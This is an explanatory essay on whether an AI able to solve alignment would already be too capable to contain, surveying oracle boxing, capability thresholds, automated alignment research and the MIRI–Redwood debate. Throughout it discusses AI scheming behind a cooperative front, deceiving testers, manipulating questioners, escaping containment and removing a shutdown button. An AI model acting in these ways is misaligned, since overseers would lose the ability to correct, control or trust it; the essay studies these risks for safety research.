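# Whether an AI capable of solving alignment is already too capable to contain

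## What is the question, and where does it come from?

AI alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend, including when nobody can check what it does. No one has demonstrated a method that works for systems much more capable than people, and one long-standing proposal is to have AI find one. Developers would build a restricted AI that only answers questions or does research, have it work on alignment, and use the results to make stronger systems safe. Critics object that any AI good enough for that job would already have the abilities the restrictions are meant to prevent.

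### Why a smarter system is hard to correct

The systems at issue are artificial neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which give the strengths of the connections inside the network. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by trial and error. The network attempts a task, a scoring procedure rates the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make better-scoring behaviour more likely. Fine-tuning is further, usually shorter, training that changes the behaviour of a network that already works. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as running programs or searching the web, instead of returning a single answer.

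This kind of training produces skill without explaining it. Holden Karnofsky gives the example of AlphaZero, a chess-playing AI, in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. Someone who wants to know why AlphaZero made a certain move will find only the strengths of connections in its neural network, not a rule about controlling the centre of the board. Researchers have learned to decode parts of some networks, but developers still judge a system largely by how it behaves.

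Behaviour is weak evidence when the system is cleverer than its judges. Karnofsky borrows an analogy from Ajeya Cotra, another writer on AI risk, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child has no references to consult and must rely on an interview or work trial they design themselves. Some applicants want to help, some want to please the child in the short run, and some want the money, but all of them have a reason to do well in the interview. Researchers call what the last group does "scheming", which means strategically pursuing a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate.

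Training can make the problem worse. If the people who score a system's answers hold a mistaken belief, they reward answers that agree with it, and the system learns to say what they want to hear. Tests are also limited, because a system that behaves well while people are in charge may behave differently once it could take charge itself, and nobody can stage that situation cleanly to find out. Developers can repair faults in ordinary software when they discover them, but a system that understands its developers' tests might show no fault until repair is no longer possible.

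### From the oracle to the AI researcher

One response is to withhold the AI's power to act. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines an Oracle AI, which "does not act in the world except by answering questions". The *Oracle AI* entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name. The paper discusses physically isolating the machine (known as boxing), the chance that an oracle would manipulate its questioners, and the problem of which questions are safe to ask. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

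People could ask an oracle about medicine or physics, but the most consequential question is how to build an AI that doesn't need the oracle's restrictions. If the answer is right and people can recognise that, they build the safe successor and the oracle has served its purpose. Karnofsky counts this among his hopes, suggesting that an AI with deliberate limits might do a great deal of research on how to achieve safety without them. One version he describes could help with alignment while knowing too little about human psychology to deceive anyone.

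More recent versions of the plan replace the oracle with an AI that does research. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* sets out the steps: develop an AI that is at least expert in AI research, use it to solve alignment, then deploy safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can). The essay expresses doubt that this will be enough, but describes the hope behind it, that AI research is a narrower task than general intelligence and gives an attacker less to exploit. According to *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, most frontier AI companies openly say they intend to automate some of their safety work. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, write that such companies may eventually let AI agents automate alignment research, and the researchers have begun testing agents on concrete alignment tasks.

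The change from oracle to researcher makes containment harder. Containment means limits on an AI's access and actions that should hold even if the AI works against its operators. An oracle can run on an isolated machine and print text. A researcher that runs experiments needs computing power, the ability to execute programs and often access to other AI systems, which give it more possible ways around those limits.

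### Two thresholds

The dilemma becomes clearer with two quantities. Let *R* be the research threshold, the lowest level of capability at which an AI can do the alignment work in question. Let *D* be the danger threshold, the level above which operators could no longer rely on containment if the AI worked against them. The plan, so far as it rests on containment, requires

*R* < *D*.

The gap is the range between *R* and *D*. Suppose that, on an invented scale, *R* is 110 and *D* is 140. A system at 120 can then do the research, and its operators can still contain it. If *R* is instead 140 and *D* is 110, no such system exists. Every AI between 110 and 140 would be too dangerous to contain and not yet good enough to solve the problem, and developers would have to pass through that range to reach one that could solve it.

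Joe Rogero raises this question in *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel* (2025), asking whether there is a "sweet spot" at which an AI can solve alignment but can neither defeat humanity nor design a successor that could. The successor clause makes the condition stricter, because an AI that poses no threat itself would still be too capable if it could build one that did. Designing AI systems is also close to the subject matter of alignment research.

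Neither threshold is fixed. *D* depends on the precautions. Replying to Rogero beneath the post, Ryan Greenblatt agreed that AIs better than the top human experts at research would probably be capable of taking over the world, but only if people deployed them widely without strong countermeasures and let industrial development continue for several years. Tighter containment raises *D* but usually reduces the amount of useful work the AI can do. *R* depends on what people want the AI to accomplish and how much of the work they do themselves.

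Even a wide gap would not be enough unless developers could aim for it and would stay in it. Rogero treats these as separate doubts. He estimated a 2% chance that AI companies will find and maintain a level at which an AI is competent enough to solve alignment but fails to notice and act on its own misalignment.

### Why one number per system is too simple

Measuring capability on a single scale makes the dilemma easy to state, but it can mislead. *Why Can't Sub-AGI Solve AI Alignment?*, a question posted online by a self-described non-expert, ranks people and tasks by a research ability that is "basically IQ". It places the ability to align AI above the average PhD holder, below the smartest living person, and even further below AGI. If that picture were right, it would seem straightforward to train an AI to the required level and stop.

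However, an AI system's abilities do not all improve at the same rate. A capability profile records how strong a system is at each skill, and two systems with the same average can have very different profiles. The scores below are invented.

| Skill (0 to 100) | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 80 | 35 |
| Mathematics and programming | 80 | 45 |
| Breaking into computer systems | 30 | 70 |
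| Persuading and deceiving people | 30 | 70 |
| Average | 55 | 55 |

Suppose that the work requires a score of at least 75 in alignment research, and that containment becomes unreliable once a system scores above 60 in either hacking or persuasion. System A can do the work and be contained, while System B can't do the work and can't be reliably contained. The average of 55 does not show this difference. If we use skill profiles instead of averages, *R* becomes a set of minimum scores in the skills that the research requires, and *D* becomes a set of score combinations that containment cannot handle. The plan then needs a system whose profile meets the minimums in *R* and avoids the combinations in *D*.

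It also needs a profile that somebody can build, and a table can't show that this is possible. Programming and breaking into computers take overlapping skills, so a real system with System A's first two scores might score above 30 on the third.

Greenblatt and Rogero discuss another way an uneven profile can cause trouble. Research requires many skills, and the weakest can hold up the whole job. If judgement about open-ended questions, for example, improved much more slowly than everything else, developers might have to build a system generally far beyond human ability to get that judgement to the required level. Greenblatt thinks no essential skill is likely to lag that badly, particularly if developers work on improving the profile. This is a forecast, though, and a skill that did lag would raise *R* even for people who otherwise agree with him.

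### Three ways an assistant can be safe

People who disagree about the plan often have different kinds of safety in mind. An assistant might be safe because it lacks the skill to escape or defeat the people guarding it, and so could not do serious harm. It might be safe because its goals don't lead it to do harm, however skilled it is. Or its answers might be too limited to cause harm, as when an oracle may reply only "yes" or "no" and people check the reply before acting on it.

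The dilemma challenges two safeguards, an AI's inability to defeat containment and limits on the answers it can give. If solving alignment takes the same skills as defeating containment, an AI that can do the first can also do the second. Limiting answers has a similar problem. A single "yes" gives an AI little opportunity to do harm, but it cannot explain how to build a safe successor. An answer long enough to explain that may also be long enough to hide a flaw that its readers miss.

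The dilemma concerns an AI's ability and not its motives, so it does not apply to an assistant that has no wish to do harm. Rogero replies that assuming good motives begs the question, because anyone who could build a powerful AI without misaligned goals would not need it to solve alignment. Greenblatt answers that an AI only just capable enough for the job may be much easier to align than one far beyond human ability.

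Their exchange shows how easily safety from containment gets confused with safety from motive. Buck Shlegeris, a colleague of Greenblatt's, read Rogero as saying that a capable AI would realise it was misaligned and therefore refuse to help. Shlegeris replied that he normally pictures people extracting useful work from AIs that may well know they are misaligned, so the safety he has in mind comes from containment. Greenblatt, in the passage Rogero had criticised, meant AIs that really are aligned. He grants part of the objection. He does not claim that AIs too weak to rebel could take over safety research entirely, because AIs given that role would be able to seize control "almost by definition". He therefore relies on motive for handover, which means letting AIs do virtually all safety research and make its main decisions. He relies on containment only for a smaller but still substantial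 amount of help.

### Who disagrees

The most prominent sceptics are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose introduction to its position, *The Problem*, presents AI as a threat of human extinction. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The online companion to the book's eleventh chapter, *Resources for Chapter 11*, lists "Can't we just direct AI to solve the problem for us?" among the questions that the chapter answers. Rogero also argues on the sceptics' side.

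Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, take the opposing side, among them Shlegeris and Greenblatt, its chief scientist. Some researchers at AI companies also favour having AI do alignment work. In 2023, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever launched a programme at OpenAI to build an automated alignment researcher. Leike now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, and Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* contrasts his outlook with Yudkowsky's. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, also argues that AIs of roughly human ability might be able to do alignment work.

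Others take neither side. Karnofsky, who discloses that his wife is a co-founder of Anthropic, has little sympathy for anyone who puts the chance of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the book's central thesis unproven and names three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The plan to use AI for alignment research would be carried out in that last period.

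Some of the disagreement is about what "alignment" means. Rogero asked Greenblatt whether aligning an AI meant giving it human values in full, so that it would keep to them even on reflection. Greenblatt said he meant something much weaker, which is that the AI robustly pursues the intended aims in practice while people defer to it on safety research.

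## What would an AI have to do to count as solving alignment?

People use "solving alignment" to mean tasks of very different difficulty, and the research threshold *R* is higher for harder tasks. The table lists five possible targets, from easiest to hardest.

| Target | What the AI would do | What people would still do |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up human researchers | Write programs and run experiments | Choose the questions, supply most of the ideas and judge the results |
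| Fix measurable faults in today's models | Find training methods that make a known fault rarer, such as cheating on programming tests | Choose the fault and the way to score it |
| Align a slightly stronger system | Train and test a successor so that it pursues the intended aims | Supervise the work and decide whether to use the successor |
| Take over all safety research | Do virtually all the research and make the main decisions | Set long-run goals and give advice when the AIs ask for it |
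| Solve alignment for a superintelligence outright | Work out how to align a system vastly better than people at almost every intellectual task | Recognise that the answer is right |

The order is approximate, since fixing a persistent fault in a current model might take more skill than some of the work on a slightly stronger one. But the targets differ enough that someone could consistently believe *R* is below the danger threshold *D* for the first two and above it for the last.

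### Help that falls short of expertise

Speeding up research requires relatively little of an AI because people can keep doing the parts it does badly. In an online discussion of handover, one researcher guessed that AIs able to finish week-long machine-learning tasks, but with no interesting ideas of their own, could make safety work five to ten times faster if they were cheap and fast enough.

The work left to people limits the gain. If AIs do a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast as people would, and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

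1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Even if the AIs worked instantly, they would have to do 80% of the work to make research five times faster and 90% to make it ten times faster. Another participant doubted that routine experiments make up so much of alignment research. Researchers lose time explaining tasks and catching mistakes, and in this participant's view real progress requires a person to understand intelligence and agency deeply. That objection doesn't rule out a smaller gain, since AIs that instantly did half the work would double the pace of research even if they contributed no insights.

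When a fault can be measured, an AI can partly make up for poor judgement by trying many fixes and keeping the one that scores best. This works less well for scheming, because a better score may mean only that the system has become better at hiding its scheming.

### What it means to solve the problem

At the other end of the range, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, gives a definition with four conditions:

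- Safety: people avoid a loss of control, in which AIs that seek power against the intentions of their designers and users become the dominant actors on the planet.
- Benefits: people gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, whether or not they choose to use them.
- Creation: people build superintelligent AI agents.
- Elicitation: people become able to get those agents to use their main beneficial abilities, safely and as well as they could if they were trying their best.

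The last two conditions separate solving the problem from other ways of escaping disaster. In Carlsmith's terms, people avoid the problem if they never build superintelligent agents, and handle it if they build such agents safely but can use them only for limited work, such as mathematics, or under extremely tight restrictions. Either course might still provide most of the benefits, for example through large numbers of fast AIs only somewhat better than people. A research AI might therefore be enough for a good outcome without meeting the full definition.

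The definition also leaves out some things that people may expect of a solution. It doesn't require a method that works for the most powerful AI physically possible, that lets its users compete with reckless developers, or that keeps AI safe permanently. A developer could even solve the problem in this sense when somebody else's rogue AI was already at large. Carlsmith accepts these limits because help from a safe superintelligence would be the best resource for dealing with the remaining problems. It would help by designing the next generation of AI, or by warning people that it could not make that generation safe.

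The first research AI doesn't have to get that far by itself. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, recommends aiming first for what he, following Leike, calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). This is an AI that safely performs all the intellectual tasks in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He reasons that building one can be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because people who could build the superintelligence unaided could also build an alignment MVP and then use its help to build the superintelligence. Starting with an MVP might work even if building the superintelligence directly would not, and he expects it to be faster, though he grants that others may dispute this.

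The plan could fail because people can't build an alignment MVP, or because no amount of expert-level research is enough, even when researchers use it to build gradually better systems. In the second case, *R* for the final target is higher than expert level, and the remaining options Carlsmith gives are to refrain from building superintelligence or to enhance human researchers, perhaps by running detailed copies of human brains on computers.

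Carlsmith also expects that any AI capable of causing a loss of control could do expert-level alignment research, partly because a rogue AI would eventually need to solve alignment for itself. If he is right, *R* for an alignment MVP is no higher than the level at which AIs could take over. But the plan also needs *R* to be far enough below that level for containment to hold, and it needs a capable AI to do the research honestly. His claim doesn't establish either.

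### Handing over the research

An alignment MVP can work under supervision. Carlsmith imagines people evaluating its research as it appears and stepping in only when they find a problem. After a handover, the AIs can no longer rely on people to catch their mistakes, so a weakness that a human colleague would have made up for can damage the whole effort.

Greenblatt calls the level of capability needed for this "Deferable AI". He places it strictly above the level at which AIs can fully automate AI research and development, but perhaps below the level at which they outperform top human experts at nearly everything.

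This level is higher than automated AI research because AI research has better feedback. A developer who tries a new training method can soon see whether the model scores higher. Safety researchers also have to work out how a future system might deceive its testers, or when it is too risky to build the next one, and waiting to see what happens could be disastrous. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* therefore sets a higher bar than the ability to automate AI development. The AIs must also anticipate safety problems, handle confusing conceptual questions and make good strategic decisions with little evidence. One participant in the discussion of Greenblatt's estimate replied that by then AI development will depend on hard-to-check judgements too, which would bring the two levels closer together.

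An AI might be good enough to defer to without outperforming humans at everything, because speed and numbers can make up for some weaknesses. Redwood Research suggests aiming for judgement and research ability comparable to those of top human safety experts. Those experts disagree, but Redwood thinks that even people with views as far apart as Soares, of MIRI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, probably reason well enough. Developers could test research ability by leaving a particular year's AI safety research out of a model's training data and asking the model to rediscover the results.

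The AIs would also have to keep their aims and judgement intact throughout a very long project. Redwood Research describes thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies running at perhaps 50 times human speed for months, which amounts to a decade or two of consecutive human work. It guesses that most of the difficulty lies in safely matching top experts for even a month, rather than in extending that to a decade.

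### Each generation aligns the next

Deferable AI would need to align only a successor slightly more capable than itself, which would then align another, and so on, so it would not need to know how to align a superintelligence. A Redwood Research post calls the condition in which this works the "Basin of Good Deference", meaning that the AIs are aligned, wise and competent enough that the successors they build are more so. The post expresses fair confidence that something like this exists but uncertainty about how hard it is to reach. Greenblatt would not call reaching it "solving the alignment problem", because people would have aligned only one particular system, possibly by a method that fails on stronger ones.

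The chain depends on the size of each step. Let *F*(*c*) be the highest level of capability that an aligned AI of capability *c* can successfully align. The chain continues as long as the next system, with capability *c′*, satisfies

*c* < *c′* ≤ *F*(*c*).

Suppose an AI at 120 on an invented scale can align systems up to 130. If the next system is at 125, the chain continues. If a new training method instead produces a system at 150, the AI at 120 can't align it, and there is no aligned system in between to help. Aligning it in one step would require the kind of ability that the chain was supposed to make unnecessary, so a single large step pushes *R* up towards the hardest target.

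Large steps are dangerous because experience with one generation may not apply to the next. According to Transformer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects problems to be particularly likely when AI goes from less powerful than humans to more powerful, because it can then take a much wider range of actions, including deception. Small steps avoid this difficulty, but an unnoticed flaw could still pass from one generation to the next.

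Handover itself might require a large step in capability. Redwood Research considers the possibility that an AI must learn from scarce evidence as efficiently as a top human expert before people can safely defer to it. Such an AI could train on far more experience than anyone gets in a lifetime, and might quickly become very superhuman. Redwood guesses, with limited confidence, that handover doesn't require such efficient learning.

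Even if AI capability rises in small steps, the steps can come too quickly for aligned AIs to keep up. Greenblatt made a rough calculation for a company that spends 5% of its resources on reducing the risk of takeover while the race for capability continues. He supposed that more than 100,000 copies of an aligned Deferable AI could find an alignment method that works for much stronger systems with the equivalent of 20 years of consecutive work. At 40 times human speed, that takes half a year. He estimated about a 65% chance that AIs three standard deviations more capable would arrive within that half-year, before the work was finished. But each improved generation along the way would also work faster, which might cut the time needed to about 0.05 years, or less than three weeks. With that adjustment, he estimated an 80% chance that the aligned AIs would keep up.

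Greenblatt described the model as oversimplified, and the answer depends heavily on the 20 years, which is a guess about how hard alignment is.

### How hard is the problem?

Some researchers now think that existing methods are nearly enough. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of Redwood Research, told Transformer that he quit his AI safety job because there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, now puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5–8% even if alignment research makes no further progress, down from 40–50%. If they are right, people may need AI only to speed up research and fix known faults, and *R* is low. But Garriga-Alonso's confidence depends on AI improving gradually. He argues that developers can fail many times and learn from it because progress has been extremely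 smooth and no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage.

Leike also thinks that developers can improve their safeguards gradually, but he describes present work as alignment "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment methods for weaknesses, agrees that overseeing systems smarter than people is the crucial problem and that nobody has yet seen how well current methods handle it. Greenblatt expects many current methods to start failing once models are far beyond human ability. On this view, today's methods might produce an alignment MVP, but that AI would have to discover many of the later methods itself, which puts *R* at about the level of the best human researchers.

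What counts as solving alignment also depends on the acceptable level of risk. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, believes safe AI is possible but that companies must make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the standards people apply to dangers such as nuclear reactors. A research AI that could make a successor fairly reliable might be far from able to meet that standard.

Rogero is much more pessimistic about how much people will have done before handover. He imagines that developers who reach Deferable AI will have done about 0.1% of the work needed to align a superintelligence. The AIs would then have to do nearly all of it, and Greenblatt's estimate of 20 years could be far too low.

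Gerrit Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that alignment has no solution. He says that human values conflict and change, so they don't provide a single fixed target, and that even well-aligned systems can cause harm through their effects on one another and on institutions. He also cites proofs that, even if somebody specifies a target, no procedure can correctly determine in every case whether certain kinds of AI system will satisfy a given alignment property on all possible inputs.

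If solving alignment means having a general procedure that guarantees it, these results imply that *R* does not exist, because greater intelligence doesn't make an impossible procedure possible. They do not rule out the easier targets, such as building one particular system and gathering good evidence that it is safe. Großmann accepts that the proofs concern the worst case and that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified aims under restricted conditions.

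Carlsmith's definition doesn't require a guarantee of this kind, so the proofs don't refute it. Großmann challenges it more directly by arguing against settling for "good enough", because rare failures add up. A system that fails once in a million tasks will fail about 100 times in 100 million, and one failure could spread if the system can copy itself. Großmann concludes that safety work must continue for as long as people use AI. A research AI could contribute to that work at many levels of ability, but it would never finish it.

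## Why do some researchers think only a dangerous AI could solve alignment?

A modest AI may be enough to speed up human research, but sceptics argue that only an AI above the danger threshold *D* could help enough to prevent disaster. They give several separate reasons, some about what the AI could do and others about what it would try to do.

| Argument | Why the research AI would be dangerous | Does it assume misaligned aims? |
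|---|---|---|
| A weak AI would not change the outcome | The abilities that could prevent disaster could also cause one | No |
| Strong planning is itself dangerous | A search that finds useful plans can also find harmful ones | No, but it assumes the search could have the wrong target |
| Nobody can state alignment formally | The AI would need a broad understanding of minds and people | No |
| A human-level AI would be stuck | Only an AI beyond human geniuses could succeed | No, but it assumes people couldn't check its aims |
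| The AI would discover its own motives | It would see that its aims differ from people's | Yes |

An argument that doesn't assume an AI has misaligned aims can show that the AI could do great harm, but not that it would try. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky gives separate reasons to expect it to try. He argues that intelligence can serve almost any goal, and that almost any goal gives an AI reason to gain resources and to deceive its programmers until it is sure of winning.

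### A weak AI would not change the outcome

Yudkowsky's argument in the essay starts from competition between developers. A careful company can build a weak, harmless AI, but this doesn't stop a careless company from building a dangerous one six months later. He calls this the "safe-but-useless" trade-off and compares the harmless AI to a sponge, which is very safe and prevents nothing. The argument has these steps:

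- About two years after the first developer becomes able to destroy the world, several others will be able to do so too.
- Somebody must therefore use an AI to stop all of them. Yudkowsky calls this a "pivotal" use.
- People can't do this now, so the AI must be able to do things that people can't work out for themselves.
- An AI that capable isn't safe through weakness. It is safe only if its builders have successfully designed it not to do harm.
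- So an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to prevent the disaster.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of a pivotal use is an AI that builds microscopic machines to destroy every GPU, the chips developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, and offers it only as a rough guide to how powerful an AI the job would require. He would accept an AI that could do the job with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He doesn't claim that alignment is impossible. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

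In September 2021, in the first of a series of written conversations, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested alignment research to Yudkowsky as a pivotal use of AI, which might seem gentler than destroying the world's chips. Yudkowsky replied that it would be more dangerous than designing microscopic machines, because the AI would have to write code for other AIs and understand human psychology in great detail.

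One reader of the conversation objected that human researchers can do useful work on alignment but can't carry out a pivotal act, so the research must take less ability than the act. An AI could therefore be better than people at the research and still be unable to perform the act, though the reader allowed that AI might pass through this range very quickly. But *D* could also lie below the levels of ability needed for both the research and the act. An AI that can't stop every other developer in the world might still be able to escape from its own developer.

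The fact that people can't solve alignment now also may not mean that an AI must think of things people can't. People may only lack time, and an AI that did ordinary research quickly would help with that. Yudkowsky's answer depends on his deadline. In 2021 he expected AI to spend less than five years at roughly human level before developers could scale it up into something that destroys the world. He thought an agreement among powerful developers to hold back would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere. But if an agreement delayed the deadline by several decades, help from a weak AI might be enough, so the argument rests partly on a political forecast. Ngo thought that he and Yudkowsky probably disagreed about geopolitics too, but they chose to discuss how minds work instead.

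### Strong planning is itself dangerous

An oracle seems safer than an agent because it gives advice and leaves people to act on it. Ngo asked Yudkowsky about an AI that makes much better plans than any human but only writes them down. Yudkowsky thought the restriction would achieve little, for the following reasons:

- A plan for a hard goal in the real world has to keep working when conditions change.
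- To find one, an AI must search a vast number of possible actions, predict their consequences and select those that lead to the goal.
- A search that powerful can also find ways to deceive or kill people, if those lead to whatever it is searching for.
- When people carry out the plan, they become one more link between the AI and the result.
- So restricting the AI to written advice leaves most of the danger in place.

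Yudkowsky uses "consequentialism" to mean selecting actions by their consequences, not the moral theory of the same name. He imagines an AI that designs molecular machines and produces DNA sequences for a laboratory to turn into proteins. Whether the AI sends a sequence to the laboratory itself or a person retypes it into an email makes no obvious difference to safety.

Ngo distinguished between an AI that solves planning problems about imaginary situations and one that pursues a goal in its actual situation. Yudkowsky agreed that the imaginary planner would be somewhat less dangerous, if anyone could build it. But if someone gave it a description of the real world as its next imaginary situation, it would produce a plan for the real world without any internal change.

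Soares, who moderated the conversations, compared a good plan to a laser beam that must hit a distant target. If fog or a mirror is in the way, the system has to refocus or redirect the beam. Shutting an AI down or changing its goal also deflects the beam. Developers therefore want a planner that corrects for almost every disturbance except the ones they cause, and Soares considers this a very unnatural combination.

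People may be unable to protect themselves by reading an AI's plans and rejecting the bad ones, because there could be too many to check. In a separate discussion of Yudkowsky's argument, which uses the example of asking for a plan to cure cancer, one participant argues that most plans that would work involve gaining resources in ways that conflict with human values, because those values are complicated and few possible plans take account of them. If one plan in 100 million were good and a person needed ten hours to check each plan, finding a good one by checking at random would take a billion hours on average, or more than 100,000 years.

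But instead of relying on chance, people can compare two bad plans and train the AI towards the better one. Researchers taught a simulated robot to backflip this way, by repeatedly choosing which of two attempts looked more like a backflip. Comparisons can lead to a very rare plan as long as people can tell which of two plans is better. If a harmful plan looks better to them, the same method leads to that plan.

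### Could an AI be good at science and bad at taking power?

Ngo accepted that an AI would be dangerous if it were good enough at planning, but he doubted that the first AI capable of useful research would plan that well. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and for competing with other people, he argued, and did very little to adapt them to science. An AI trained mainly on science might therefore become as good as Einstein at science well before it became comparably good at taking over the world.

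A later comment, apparently by Ngo, describes somebody watching animals evolve and wondering whether the first species to take over the world will already have solved the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics. The commenter's answer is no, because human intelligence is better suited to building civilisations than to mathematics. The commenter hopes that an AI capable of groundbreaking science will have the opposite strengths and be comparatively bad at taking power.

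The same commenter tested Yudkowsky's argument by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, such as beating a chess grandmaster, founding a billion-dollar company, solving alignment or taking over the galaxy. Chess programs search through possible moves and evaluate the results, yet they are harmless, so anyone who thinks powerful search is dangerous has to say where the danger begins. One participant suggested that it depends on the task's difficulty and how much it involves the outside world. Chess is easy and isolated, proving the Riemann hypothesis is difficult but isolated, and founding a large company is difficult and involves the outside world at every step. Yudkowsky told Ngo that the danger depends partly on whether an AI can learn new subjects for itself. Alignment research looks dangerous by this test because nobody knows in advance which subjects it will require.

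Yudkowsky agreed, in a broad sense, that skill at science might be easier to reach than skill at taking power, but he expects people to overestimate the gap because they don't understand what the skills have in common. He compared the problem to building an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones. This is possible in principle, but the easiest way to learn to drive a red car also teaches the AI to drive a blue one. His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who could make stone tools and outwit their rivals, and the resulting brains could also build nuclear power stations, an ability that natural selection had never favoured.

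Ngo argued that human abilities transfer so widely because genes pass on very little of what parents have learned. Each person has to learn about the world from the beginning, so evolution had to favour general learning. A neural network keeps what it has learned in its weights and might need less of this general ability. Yudkowsky accepted that this difference was real. The difference weakens the comparison with evolution, but doesn't show how far an AI could get in science before it became dangerous.

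Ngo cited GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as evidence that an AI can have knowledge without seeking goals, since it could do some reasoning but did little to pursue goals. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 had memorised many shallow patterns, and that this wouldn't be enough to reach AGI. Ngo also said he would be much less optimistic if developers had needed to train language models on complex tasks in interactive environments before the models could reason. GPT-3 is therefore weak evidence about an automated alignment researcher, which has to choose and run its own experiments.

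Developers might also try to keep an AI from pursuing long projects. Ngo suggested training it only on experiments that last hours or days, so that it would lose track of what it was doing after a week or a month. Yudkowsky replied that an AI's skills can extend beyond the range it was trained on. As he recalled, developers had trained a model called Transformer-XL on passages of about 380 tokens, or pieces of words, and found that it could handle passages of about 4,000.

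Even if Ngo is right about an AI's relative strengths, its absolute skill at taking power could still be too high. If containment becomes unreliable once an AI scores above 60 for persuasion, as in the earlier example, then an AI that scores 95 for research and 65 for persuasion is still too dangerous to contain, even though it is much better at research. The commenter who is apparently Ngo accepts that a general enough AI could take over easily even if that was not what it did best. Developers are also aiming for broad ability rather than an uneven profile. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, the leading companies want AI that can do anything a person can, from theoretical physics to handling social situations.

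### Nobody can state alignment formally

Yudkowsky's concerns are weakest for an AI that only proves theorems. He imagined aliens who would give people an aligned superintelligence in return for a proof of the abc conjecture, a hard problem in number theory, in a form that a computer could check. In that case, he thought, there might be a way to save the world. Developers could try to build an AI that memorised huge numbers of simple proof patterns and combined them in very long searches, without ever understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. But he saw no significant overlap between this task and solving alignment. The argument behind that judgement can be put as follows:

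- A computer can check a proof only if somebody has stated exactly what the proof must show.
- Nobody has stated alignment as a theorem whose proof would solve the problem.
- The AI would therefore have to help work out what the problem is, by forming hypotheses about minds, testing them and explaining the results to people.
- This takes broad knowledge of people, AI systems and the rest of the world.
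- An AI with such knowledge, and the skill to use it, could also manipulate people or build a dangerous successor.

Yudkowsky regards designing experiments as a form of planning, since the researcher searches for a set-up whose results will depend on which hypothesis is true. He thought that an AI that only analysed other people's data, such as records from a particle collider, might be less dangerous than one that ran experiments, but he couldn't think of a pivotal use for the data-only AI.

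Even small parts of alignment have proved hard to state. Yudkowsky describes a workshop where a roomful of people spent several days trying, and failing, to define an AI that would let its operators shut it down but not steer them into doing so. Some such definitions describe an AI that is certain nobody will ever press the shutdown button. That AI has no use for the button, so it would tend to remove it when it redesigns itself.

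People who think this argument goes too far have suggested that researchers could formalise some useful pieces of the problem and give them to a theorem prover. Others suggest using an AI that only predicts text. A user might give it the title page of an alignment textbook dated 2067 and ask it to continue. One reply was that a model able to write the textbook might already be capable enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could prove that no other prompt would turn the same ability to harmful ends. Yudkowsky similarly argues that to predict the writing of a deep thinker, an AI needs that thinker's abilities.

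The weakest step in the argument is the inference that broad knowledge makes an AI dangerous. Some alignment work, such as interpreting the internals of a neural network, might take little skill at persuasion, and an AI can know a lot about people without having practised manipulating them. But an AI that understood other AI systems well enough to align them would probably also be able to help build a more powerful one.

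### Alignment research can make AI more capable

Soares has a related worry that would apply even if the research AI were honest and stayed contained. He expects the detailed workings of a modern network to be a tangle of accidents and inefficient shortcuts. Researchers would have to understand this tangle to direct the AI reliably, but that understanding would also show them how to make it reason faster and with fewer mistakes. Soares guesses that the first big gains in capability would come before the first big gains in alignment.

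He concludes that alignment research would always lag behind capability research, because somebody else could use each new insight to build a stronger AI. Using an AI to do the research wouldn't change this, since he expects AIs to be able to help with capability research long before they can help with alignment. Even if the AI were contained, its discoveries could still spread.

Soares presents much of this as a guess, and some discoveries may help alignment much more than capability. A better test for deception, for example, might do little to help a developer make a network learn faster. The danger also depends on who uses the results, and a developer willing to give up the commercial advantage could keep them secret and apply them only to alignment. Soares no longer thinks people can feasibly finish the alignment work first. He recommends stopping and looking for another route to a good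 future, such as copying human minds into computers.

### A human-level AI would be stuck too

Yudkowsky and Soares put the dilemma most directly in chapter 11 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which has the title *An Alchemy, Not a Science*. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* quotes the central passage, and the argument in it runs:

- People don't know how to solve alignment.
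- An AI no more intelligent than people wouldn't know either, and if it was honest it would say so.
- The job therefore needs an AI more intelligent than the greatest human geniuses.
- People should not build or trust such an AI until they have solved alignment.
- So they would need the solution before they could use the AI that was supposed to find it.

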